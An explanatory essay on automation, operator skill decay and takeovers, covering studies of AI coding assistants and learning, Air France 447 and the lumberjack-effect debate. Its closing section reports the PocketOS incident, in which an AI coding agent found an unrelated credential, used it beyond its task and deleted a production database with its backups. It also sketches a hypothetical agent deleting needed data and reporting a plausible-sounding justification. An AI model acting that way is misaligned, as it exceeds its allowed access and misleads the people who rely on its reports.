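The best controlled evidence on learning comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar software library, a collection of ready-made code. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The AI group had finished the tasks only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

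The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding out why code fails. People without the assistant had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. Debugging is also the skill a person needs most when supervising AI-written code.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked.

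| Way of using the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

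Weighted by group size, quiz scores averaged about 33% for the twelve people in the first three rows and about 69% for the twelve in the last three, slightly higher than for people without AI. So using the assistant didn't necessarily prevent learning, even when it wrote the code. But the groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to work. Curious or capable programmers may ask more questions and would do better on any quiz.

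*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares this trial with others and finds that several share its weakness of randomising who got the AI but not how people used it. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain was still there a week later. The gains went mainly to people who asked for explanations, while people who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, found that assistance improved immediate performance but harmed later unaided performance, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. The average effects on unaided performance were opposite, but in both cases asking for explanations or hints was associated with better learning than asking for finished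 text or solutions.

Design may also help. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), 54 learners practised algorithms using a system built for teaching, a chatbot told to act as a teacher, or an ordinary chatbot. The teaching system produced the largest gains. Its developers ran the study. They included no group that learned without AI, so they could not tell whether even the best system beats unaided practice.

Good work done with AI is also weak evidence of what a newcomer has learned. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a study of 55 programming students. On one task, students with AI took 5.9 minutes and those without it took 11.4. Straight after the session, only 48% of the students who had used AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of those who had not. The students without AI also did better on a wider quiz, both then and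 at a later test. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who solved logic puzzles with AI did worse once they lost it than one would expect from their assisted scores.

An employer who sees only the assisted work therefore can't tell who has learned. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site with no enforced limits on AI and checked which of them qualified for supervised contests that ban it. The results fit the idea that supervised contests separate people who use AI alongside practice from those who use it instead of practice. A company that wants its junior engineers to take over one day could use a supervised test to make the same distinction.

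Most of these experiments lasted about an hour, and none followed a beginner through years of work. They show that people can finish a task with AI and learn less from it than they would without it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* goes further, claiming that some users may never acquire the foundations of expertise. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but nobody has yet observed it over a career.

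### Manual work and simulators

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She added that if this suggestion is "laughable", the owner must provide a simulator.

The US Federal Aviation Administration gave similar advice in January 2013. After seeing an increase in manual handling errors, it encouraged airlines to include hand flying in normal operations and in training, because continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual flying skills. Three years later, as Gan and Gan recount, government auditors found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient. They also found that it was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand, so the effect of its advice is unknown.

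Practice maintains only the skills it exercises. Eleven of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study at least sometimes flew by hand with help from the flight director, a display that shows which way to move the controls. The researchers doubted that this keeps a pilot's instrument scanning sharp, since the display already works out the control movements. And no amount of hand flying would teach a pilot to notice that she has passed the point for breaking off a landing.

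Other rules require a minimum of recent experience. According to Gan and Gan, a US airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Reactor operators also take an operating test each year and practise specified abnormal events. A pilot could satisfy the take-off rule and still be unable to diagnose a false airspeed reading, because the rule only requires repetitions. The annual test is a better safeguard because it examines what the operator can do.

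Working without automation can make results worse, sometimes for the public. The 747 pilots made somewhat more speed and altitude errors on arrival when flying by hand than with the autopilot. An airline can limit the risk by keeping such practice to quiet airspace and good weather. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI and 31.9% before they had it. If they did one examination in five without it to stay in practice, their overall detection rate would fall by about 1.5 percentage points, and some patients would go home with a polyp that the software might have found. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so the same practice would not lower their detection rate.

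Simulators avoid that risk. Bainbridge thought that a very primitive one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that fast and accurate reactions required an expensive, realistic one. Pictures of a control panel are enough to teach operators to diagnose faults they can recognise from steady readings. If they have to notice how the readings change, the simulator has to show those changes. In medicine, a meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training did.

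The pilot study indicates that not all training helps. Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline at least sometimes had them practise with puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures, so pilots learn those instead of learning how to diagnose.

### Rehearsing failures in live software

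Software teams can practise on the real system through chaos engineering, in which they deliberately break part of a live service to see whether the automation and the staff cope. The shop's engineer could take a healthy server out of service on a quiet evening, switch off the control program and put the server back by hand. She would find out whether her instructions still work and she still has the right passwords, which a simulator might not reveal.

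She also has to avoid causing the outage she is practising for. At busy times the shop can spare only two servers, so if a rehearsal removes one, the shop can lose only one more to a real breakdown. Rehearsals also take time. Ten engineers who each rehearse for two hours a month spend 240 hours a year. If this shortens one outage a year by an hour, it is worthwhile only when an hour's outage costs more than 240 hours of work. That is probably true for a large cloud company but not for a small shop.

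Rehearsals cover only failures that somebody has thought of. AWS's database team had practised for a stalled system before the October 2025 outage, but many of their tools depended on the part that broke. Bainbridge saw the same limit in simulators, which cannot reproduce unknown faults. She recommended teaching general strategies instead, by giving trainees rare events that only the trainer knows about, so that they practise solving problems from the information they have. Written procedures cannot cover every case, and she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them "to provide intelligence".

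For the engineer, this might mean a drill in which a colleague breaks something on a test copy of the shop and doesn't tell her what. She has to decide which readings to trust, what she can safely rule out and how to stop the damage before she knows the cause. AWS's engineers similarly turned off the DNS automation in every region before they understood the fault. To find out whether such drills work, a team would need to test people on faults they haven't practised, because a better time on the same drill may only show that they remember it.

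### How much skill to hold in reserve

Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to explain why even a sensible company may let its staff's skill decline. In the model, an automated checker and a group of people both look for errors. The checker occasionally stops working, leaving the people to look for errors alone. Their skill fades unless the company pays for practice or training.

The model measures how well anyone can tell a faulty piece of work from a sound one by d′, a standard index from the theory of signal detection:

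d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. If the people and the checker make their mistakes independently, their contributions add up when squared:

d′² = basic evidence + human skill + checker

The company minimises the combined cost of practice, training and missed errors. Gan and Gan calculated what the company would do with three checkers of different quality, assuming people wrongly flag 5% of sound work.

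| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with the checker | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The company with the best checker has the least prepared staff. Its checker contributes 16 to d′², while human skill contributes 0.48. One more unit of skill would raise the share of errors caught by about 0.2 percentage points while the checker works, but by almost 16 points when it fails. Since the checker nearly always works, the extra skill looks like a poor investment. The model produces this result, which is close to the irony Bainbridge ended with, without assuming that managers are careless or that someone else bears the harm.

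The same model also supports choosing the better checker. Over a long period that includes the failures, the company with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors and the company with the worst misses 15.0%. A company that cares only about the total should buy the best checker and accept the bad days. A company that can't tolerate a bad day also needs a minimum standard for staff skill. Requiring staff to be able to catch at least half of the errors on their own adds about 15% to the cost with the best checker and nothing with the other two.

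Retraining after the checker fails comes too late for the first decisions. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, they must begin with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37, times the skill they need. An easier emergency measure is to accept more false alarms. If the staff with the best checker flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors at the start of the failure instead of 21.5%, without any extra skill, but other work waits while someone sorts out the false alarms.

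These numbers are illustrations, and Gan and Gan say that no existing study isolates the link between less practice and worse checking later. The result also depends on the checker being a substitute for people. If skilled staff get more out of a good checker than unskilled staff, a better checker could make their skill more valuable. The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed, but the crew at Amsterdam, for example, did not know.

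Its most useful practical suggestion is to measure the reserve by having staff look for planted errors among sound cases without the checker's help. With 100 planted errors and 100 sound cases, the test can detect a large shortfall but not a small decline from one period to the next. It also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

### When a lost skill does no harm

People have lost many skills to machines without regretting it, and a company that preserved every old one would waste a lot of time. It doesn't need to preserve a skill that nobody will need even if the automation fails. A second independent system may take over, or the work may be able to wait. If the software that marks polyps breaks down, a clinic can postpone a routine examination until someone repairs it. Gan and Gan accept that the necessary human reserve can be small or even zero in such cases.

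But a skill can look obsolete while people still need part of it, as with navigating by radio beacon now that aircraft have map displays. The pilots in the simulator could still tune the beacons, but they had trouble knowing where they were and what came next, which a pilot needs to know with any equipment. Shen and Tamkin left writing code out of their programming quiz, partly because an AI query or a web search easily corrects syntax mistakes. Forgetting the exact form of a command is therefore mostly harmless, but an engineer who can no longer debug can't judge the code that the AI writes.

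Operators also still need their skills when automation covers only part of the job. Pedersen and colleagues caution that their software may miss abnormal tissue in patients with inflammatory bowel disease, because that tissue can look different from what the software was trained to recognise. Doctors who examine these patients need to be able to find what the software misses, even when it is working as designed.

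It is safer for a company to keep operators practising a skill until the automation has handled rare failures for some years than to stop when it first performs well. If the company gives up a skill by mistake while experienced staff remain, it can still ask them to practise and teach it. After they retire, it would have to train people from the beginning, possibly without anyone who knows how. Losing a skill may also matter to the worker, even when the loss does not affect safety. Bainbridge observed that skill is a large part of a person's standing at work, and that operators reduced to monitoring sometimes insisted on high pay as the last sign of a status their job no longer justified.

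## Taking over when the automation fails

Operators who have kept all their skills can still handle a takeover badly, because they don't know what happened while the automation was in control. Suppose the shop's engineer practises every week and put a server back in service by hand yesterday. When an alarm wakes her at three in the morning, the control program has been acting for some time on readings she never saw. She can't use her skill well until she knows what state the shop is in.

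To take over, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, find out what the automation has already done, diagnose the fault and act. The engineer might need two minutes to wake up and read the alarm, five to learn that the program has removed six servers, ten to trace the missing replies to a broken network link, and three to put the servers back. If early customers will overload the remaining servers in eight minutes, her 20-minute response will be too late even if she makes no mistakes.

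She can save time by switching the program off before she looks for the cause. This takes a minute and prevents further removals, whatever the cause turns out to be. Pilots similarly learn to get the aircraft under control before looking for the fault. Acting before diagnosing works only if the system has a state it can safely be left in, and if the operator can put it there without knowing the cause.

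Researchers call an operator "out of the loop" when she has not been controlling the system and so lacks situation awareness. Mica Endsley, the human-factors researcher whose definition most studies use, divides situation awareness into three levels: seeing what the system is doing, understanding what that means and foreseeing what will happen next. An operator can reach one level without reaching the next. The engineer may see that six servers are out of service without understanding that they are healthy. She may understand that and still not foresee that the program will remove a seventh in 30 seconds.

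Bainbridge noticed how long this knowledge takes to build. Operators who ran a process by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who takes over from automation in an emergency has to get the same feel for the plant while a fault is in progress, perhaps in only seconds. Bainbridge expected the operator's first decisions to rest on very little information.

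### Faults that automation hides

Operators have to notice a failure before they can take over, and automation can delay their noticing by keeping everything looking normal. The autopilot at Amsterdam raised the nose to stay on the descent path while the aircraft lost speed. This can also happen much more slowly in a plant.

Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank at a constant level by adjusting an inlet valve that can supply up to 100 litres a minute. The factory uses 60. A pipe below the tank starts to leak, and the leak grows by one litre a minute every hour. The controller keeps opening the valve to compensate, so for 40 hours an operator watching the level sees no change. Then the valve is fully open, the level starts to fall, and the operator has to take over with a leak of 40 litres a minute and no spare capacity.

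If she takes over earlier, she may be misled in another way. Suppose she switches to manual control after 30 hours and sets the valve to its usual 60. The level immediately starts falling by 30 litres a minute, and she may well conclude that she has done something wrong.

The leak shows in the valve's position, which the controller has been changing all along. An alarm set to sound when the valve passes 80 litres a minute would give her 20 hours' warning, but it would also sound whenever the factory drew more than that on a busy day. A meter on the factory's supply would allow a better alarm that compares the water going in with the water the factory uses. If it sounded at a difference of five litres a minute, she would have 35 hours' warning.

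Compensation also makes a handover more abrupt. When a controller corrects a fault until it reaches its limit, the operator takes over a system that is already in serious trouble. If the controller had reported how much it was correcting, she could have stepped in earlier, while the problem was still small.

### Air France flight 447

Air France flight 447 had the comparison of readings that was missing at Amsterdam, and it worked. The Airbus A330 crashed on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people aboard. The official account is BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

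The aircraft was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, tubes that measure the pressure of oncoming air, which computers use to calculate airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The computers detected inconsistent speed measurements and stopped using them, and the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected.

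| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Begins to roll to the right | The copilot on the right takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 5 | Brief stall warning | The other copilot asks, "What is that?" |
| 11 | Climbing | He says, "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 | Left-hand airspeed display correct again, at 223 knots | He has asked the flying copilot several times to descend |
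| 46 | Continuous stall warning begins | The flying copilot selects full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| About 60 | All three airspeed displays agree again, at 185 knots | He keeps pulling the nose up |
| 97 | Falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returns |
| 263 | Hits the sea | |

The pilots noticed a problem immediately because the autopilot's disconnection set off a loud warning. The warning drew their attention to the autopilot but didn't indicate why it had disconnected. They found for themselves, within 11 seconds, that the airspeed readings were missing.

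Finding out what the automation had done was much harder. The flight-control computers had detected a sudden drop in several measured speeds, but the crew got no message about it. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and a change in how the controls worked. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which BEA thought could make a crew fear they were flying too fast.

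The engines were also set too low for level flight. A few seconds before the disconnection, the crew had chosen a slightly lower speed, so the automation had reduced thrust. The disconnection then locked thrust at 84% on the engines' main gauge, while level flight required 95%. The crew did not start to correct this for 18 seconds.

For the third step, diagnosis, the crew had a written procedure for unreliable airspeed, which was to switch off the automation that uses airspeed and set a pitch angle and thrust known to keep the aircraft level. Neither copilot called for the procedure. Both had practised it in a simulator some months earlier, but at low altitude and without the stream of messages they now faced.

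These two men were not the only pilots who failed to connect the lost speeds with the right procedure in the manual. The BEA compared 17 similar events and found that crews rarely used it. Many also thought that the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation.

Their control of the aircraft was more unusual. The flying copilot raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed as it gained height. Investigators could explain the first pull by his surprise and his lack of practice in flying by hand at that altitude, but they could not say with certainty why he kept pulling. He had wanted to climb out of the cloud earlier, and he may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. The flight director may also have prompted him to keep pulling. Its crossbars disappeared when the speed readings failed and later came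 back by themselves, and they were displaying a command for a slight climb when the continuous stall warning began.

#### What the controls and the warning concealed

The A330's control system also hid the loss of speed. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot who stays level while slowing down has to pull harder and harder on the control column, so he can feel that he is approaching a stall. After the A330 rejected the airspeeds, it entered a mode in which the computers made that correction for him, and the aircraft could slow to a stall without any movement of the stick. The certification authorities had accepted this behaviour because other protections prevent a stall in normal operation, but the fault removed those protections too.

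The stall warning then became misleading. The aircraft's computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, and the warning stopped without a valid reading. By the time the captain returned, the angle was over 40 degrees and the measured speed was so low that the warning stopped. When the copilot who was flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped again.

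The designers' rule is understandable, since airspeed below 60 knots normally means that an aircraft is on the ground or that its speed reading is wrong. A 2011 statement in BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A330 registered F-GZCP operated by Air France* describes the angle as one that pilots never encounter in flight tests and that nobody had even considered. But the check meant to exclude false readings also rejected accurate ones, so the crew heard a warning when they did the right thing and none when they did the wrong thing. The intermittent warning is only part of the explanation, because the same statement notes that the warning had earlier sounded for 54 seconds without a break and the crew had not reacted appropriately then either.

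The captain's return shows that skill is of little use without current knowledge. He had almost 11,000 hours of flying experience and had been away for less than ten minutes. The copilots told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. The aircraft was still close to its cruising height but falling fast, and the displays did not show how this had happened. To find out, he would have had to question the copilots about the previous minute and a half, but there was no time, and he did not identify the stall.

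#### What rejecting the signal achieved

The fault that made the crew take over lasted about a minute. All the airspeed displays were then correct for a while, until the stall disrupted them again. The engines and controls worked throughout. The remaining problem was the state the crew had put the aircraft in while trying to understand what was happening.

Rejecting the false speeds therefore did little to protect the passengers, but that does not make it a bad decision. At Amsterdam the automation acted on a false height, and the A330's autopilot might have done something equally harmful with a speed of 60 knots. In the earlier airspeed failures, no crew strayed significantly from its flight path, even though most did not follow the procedure. According to the BEA, such an event does not endanger the flight as long as speed, pitch and thrust stay as they were.

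Some invented numbers show how much depends on the handover. Suppose automation receives 1,000 false signals, rejects 99% of them, and hands control to a crew whenever it rejects one. Crews mishandle 5% of these takeovers. If every accepted false signal and every mishandled takeover causes an accident, there are ten accidents from bad signals and about 50 from bad takeovers. Rejecting 99.9% of false signals would prevent nine of the accidents from bad signals, while halving the share of mishandled takeovers would prevent about 25 accidents.

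Airbus, Air France and the aviation authorities had put most of their effort into the first kind of improvement. They knew the probes could ice up, and Air France had begun fitting a better model, modifying the first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident. They considered the remaining risk acceptable partly because a procedure existed. Like Boeing with the 737's autothrottle, they counted the crew's response as a safeguard without finding out how often crews responded that way.

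The investigators also found a flaw in the plan itself. It assumed that the crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. But because the crew hadn't steadied the aircraft, they had no attention left for diagnosis, and without a diagnosis they didn't know how to steady it. The plan treated the two steps as separate safeguards, but they could fail together.

### Does more automation make takeovers worse?

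A single accident can't show whether the crew would have done better with less automation. Experimenters can test this by giving people different amounts of automation, making it fail and comparing how well they take over.

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested how people take over from failed automation in a simulated navigation task. Participants made decisions with different levels of help from an expert system, a program that follows stored rules. Some had no help, some got advice they could accept or reject, and at the highest level the system decided alone. Then the expert system failed and everyone had to decide unaided. People who had worked with full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide than people who had worked by hand. Those who had intermediate help did better than those who had full automation. Perceived workload did not differ reliably between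 the groups.

The researchers attributed the loss of understanding mainly to participants going from choosing actions to watching a machine choose them. Lost skill is an unlikely explanation, because the experiment was too short for much skill to fade. But the participants were students doing a single task in a laboratory, so their delayed decisions may not predict what an experienced crew would do.

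#### The lumberjack effect

Later researchers looked for the same pattern across many studies. They measured the degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does, from gathering information to acting. A medical system might highlight abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or give the drug through an automatic pump. Each step adds to the degree of automation, and so does giving the machine more independence within a step.

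In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues restated their familiar claim that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but worsens performance when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

The main evidence is the team's 2014 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 18 earlier experiments. The experiments used such different tasks and measures that the researchers could not simply average the scores. Instead, they ranked each experiment's conditions from least to most automated and its results from lowest to highest, counting differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is +1 if every increase in automation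 goes with a higher score, −1 if every increase goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. The benefit for routine work is the best supported, and the other results are more mixed. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not differ in four and rose in two. Higher automation *raised* workload in two experiments. The ranks also omit the size of each difference, so a designer cannot tell from a correlation of −0.34 whether a takeover would take two seconds longer or two minutes.

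Endsley and Kiris had suggested that an intermediate degree of automation might be best. The meta-analysis gave this only limited support, because it found no degree below which extra automation was free of risk. It did find a boundary that seemed to matter, between automation that only gathers or analyses information and automation that also selects or carries out actions. In six experiments with participants on both sides of this boundary, the correlation between degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90.

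That figure has influenced much design advice, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured how well people worked by hand after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group. The idea is still plausible, because people who must choose each action need to know enough about the system to do so.

Even if the lumberjack effect were reliable, it would not be enough to decide how much to automate. Suppose a higher degree of automation saves one minute on each of 999 routine tasks but makes the one failure take five hours longer to repair. The operator saves 999 minutes and loses 300, so the extra automation is worth having. But the time saved would hardly matter if the failure could sink a ship.

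#### The dispute over expert operators

Nearly all the participants in the 18 experiments were novices at the task, and most were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the results applied to experts in complex workplaces. In 2019 they published a study of professional crews in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three levels of help from a computerised procedure system. During the test, a valve failed to close.

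With more automation, the crews did not handle the failed valve significantly worse, and they did better on the study's measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the automation never failed. The faulty valve was part of the plant, while the procedure system, whose degree of automation the study varied, kept working. A tool for managing faults might well help operators handle a fault better, but that would not show how they would cope if the tool stopped working or gave a wrong instruction.

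They also questioned the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the supposed trade-off. The crews reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, and Wickens and colleagues thought these reports deserved more weight.

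Their last objection was that each condition had only eight crews. With so few, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 1.2 standard deviations. The comparison could easily have missed a moderate disadvantage.

These objections are strong against the claim that the lumberjack effect does not exist among experts, but weaker against Jamieson and Skraaning's observation that more automation did no detectable harm when professionals faced a broken valve. A plant owner deciding whether to buy a procedure system would want to know about that result. Wickens and colleagues were also defending their own work, though they accepted that the lack of real operators was a drawback of the meta-analysis and that the question remained open.

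### What counts as a failure

Much of this dispute is about what it means for automation to fail. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson returned to the question and argued that researchers' idea of automation failure had been too simple, which drew replies from other researchers. The accidents described so far suggest that Skraaning and Jamieson's criticism has some merit.

On flight 447, a loud warning sounded when the autopilot stopped, so the crew first had to work out why they were suddenly flying by hand. The crews at Amsterdam and San Francisco first had to realise that they needed to take over. A laboratory study in which a decision aid abruptly disappears is a fair model of flight 447, but it cannot test whether people notice that they need to take over, because the disappearance is obvious.

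The experiments therefore give designers some reason to keep operators involved in choosing actions when automation may stop without warning and the operators must then do its work at once. But they give little reason to withhold a tool that helps operators deal with faults in other equipment, provided that the tool is unlikely to fail at the same time as that equipment.

### What helps a handover

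In its investigation of flight 447, the BEA listed the conditions for relying on a crew to handle a sudden fault. The signs of the fault must be believable and strong enough to draw the crew away from their current task. The crew must be able to identify the problem quickly from what they see. They must have rehearsed their first actions until these are automatic, and nothing in the cockpit should suggest doing something else. On flight 447, the autopilot warning was strong enough to get the crew's attention, but hardly any of the other conditions were met.

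#### State, record, warning and time

A display should show the state of the automation as well as the state of the process. On flight 447, the most useful addition might have been a single line showing that the airspeed readings disagreed and that the computers had rejected them. BEA listed the lack of a clear display of this among the factors that explained the accident. Simply adding more information would not necessarily have helped, since the screen already showed many messages. The equivalent for the shop is a screen that distinguishes "server 4 is faulty" from "server 4 has not responded, and neither has anything else on its network".

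The display should also show the automation's target. The flight director's target was a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, but a pilot could learn this only by reading a small panel of mode labels while he was fully occupied.

A short record of automated actions helps someone who has to take over partway through a failure. The returning captain needed to know that the airspeed readings had failed and that the aircraft had climbed 3,000 feet and then stalled. The shop's engineer would need a similarly short record: the program removed servers 2, 5 and 7 at 2:41 because they missed three checks, and customers were still completing orders on all three. She could then see what to undo and why the program was probably wrong. A complete log contains the same facts, but she would have to find them among thousands of lines while the shop was failing.

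An early warning lets the operator take over while the problem is smaller. Designers can often base the warning on how much the automation is compensating, as with the valve on the leaking tank. They can also make the automation hand over control before it reaches its limit, but this leads to more handovers, many of them unnecessary.

Designers can also give operators time to catch up by having the automation keep the system in a safe condition. For a while after its airspeed readings fail, an aircraft needs only a sensible pitch angle and thrust, which the written procedure tells pilots to set. A computer with reliable pitch readings could hold both for half a minute instead of disconnecting immediately. This would add automation that could have its own faults, and it would depend on the computer rejecting only the readings that were wrong. It would still have suited flight 447, where the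 airspeed readings recovered within about a minute.

The shop's program could do something similar at much less risk. When several servers stop responding together, it could stop making changes and call the engineer. She can take as long as she likes if the servers are healthy, and if they are broken, removing them would not have helped much.

#### Tests of transparency

Experiments give some evidence that people recover better when they can see what the automation is doing. In 2007 Seppelt and Lee tested this in a driving simulator with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Some drivers had a display that continuously showed the gap, how fast it was closing and how these related to the system's limits. When traffic required harder braking than the cruise control could provide, drivers with the display braked faster and more consistently and avoided collisions.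 They also tended to switch the system off before it reached its limit.

The display also helped people driving without cruise control keep their distance. Part of its benefit may therefore have come from better information about the road, and a similar display of the automation's inner workings might help less.

In a simulator study with licensed nuclear operators, Burns and colleagues (2008) tested displays that show how the parts of a process depend on one another. The displays improved situation awareness mainly in events that the plant's designers had not anticipated. This is encouraging because operators have no procedure for such events. But this result concerns awareness, and an operator who understands a fault may still fail to correct it in time.

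The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that better displays of the automation weakened the lumberjack effect. It compared so few experiments that it would probably have missed a real benefit, so this is only weak evidence against transparency. The simulator tests may overstate how much displays would help in daily use. Their participants met several faults within a short time, so they had good reason to keep looking at the displays.

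## AI agents with operational credentials

The automation in the accidents described so far could do only a few things. An autothrottle moves the thrust levers, and the shop's control program takes servers offline. Someone who takes over from an AI agent has more to find out, because the agent may have run any command its credentials allow.

### How an agent works on a live system

Suppose the shop replaces its control program with an AI agent and gives it credentials for the servers, the network and the database. The agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that runs the commands the model writes. One night an alarm signals that orders are failing. The model writes a command to fetch the latest error messages, and the program runs it and adds the output to the text the model works from. One of the messages is about a full disk, and the model infers that this is the cause.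 It writes a command to list the largest files, then one to delete a file from that list, then one to check whether orders are going through. This loop continues until the model writes a final report, or a limit or a person stops it.

The old control program also turned signals into decisions and actions, but it followed a rule an engineer had written in advance. Unlike an agent, it could not look for more evidence or do anything she had not thought of. On the night the network link broke, an agent could have noticed that all ten servers went silent together, checked the sales records and found that customers were still buying. It might then have left the servers alone and reported the broken link, even though nobody had written a rule for that.

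The weak point is what the agent infers from its readings. Suppose it needs disk space and finds a database named "orders-copy" that hasn't changed for a month. It concludes that the database is a leftover and deletes it, but the finance staff use it for the yearly accounts. The readings were accurate, but the agent's conclusion about what the database was for was an unvalidated signal, and a sensible-sounding explanation in its report could make it look checked. The deletion wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because the disk alarm would stop and the repair would seem to have worked.

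An agent that makes ten judgements in a row, each with a 98% chance of being right, gets all ten right about 82% of the time. That figure overstates the danger when the agent can correct its mistakes. If it opens the wrong log, the output will probably show the mistake, and the agent loses a few seconds. But if it deletes the wrong data, seeing the mistake in the output does not restore the data.

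The agent's actions are also harder to predict. The worst the old program can do is remove all ten servers. To work out the worst the agent could do, the engineer would have to list everything its credentials permit, plus anything permitted by other credentials it might find. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same alarm can lead to different commands on different nights. If an agent mishandles a particular fault 3% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that 100 rehearsals of that fault will not reveal the problem.

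### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car-rental businesses. An AI agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers depended on. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept the database with Railway, which rents out servers and storage.

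Most of the public account comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage. To do so, it looked for a token that Railway would accept and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

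PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses for its services. Crane did not know that the token could also delete live data. The agent sent Railway one request naming the volume to delete, and Railway deleted it without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

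#### Where the accounts differ

In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that the deletion was immediate and could not be undone. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds. The agent used an older interface meant for programs, which had no such delay. Railway has since added one.

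Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how far customers could limit Railway tokens. Crane wrote that customers could not limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab listed tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but conceded that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Both are partly right. A token limited to staging might well have kept the agent away from the live volume, but Abdelwahab's list included no ordinary token that could only manage web addresses, although he mentioned finer permissions for third-party apps.

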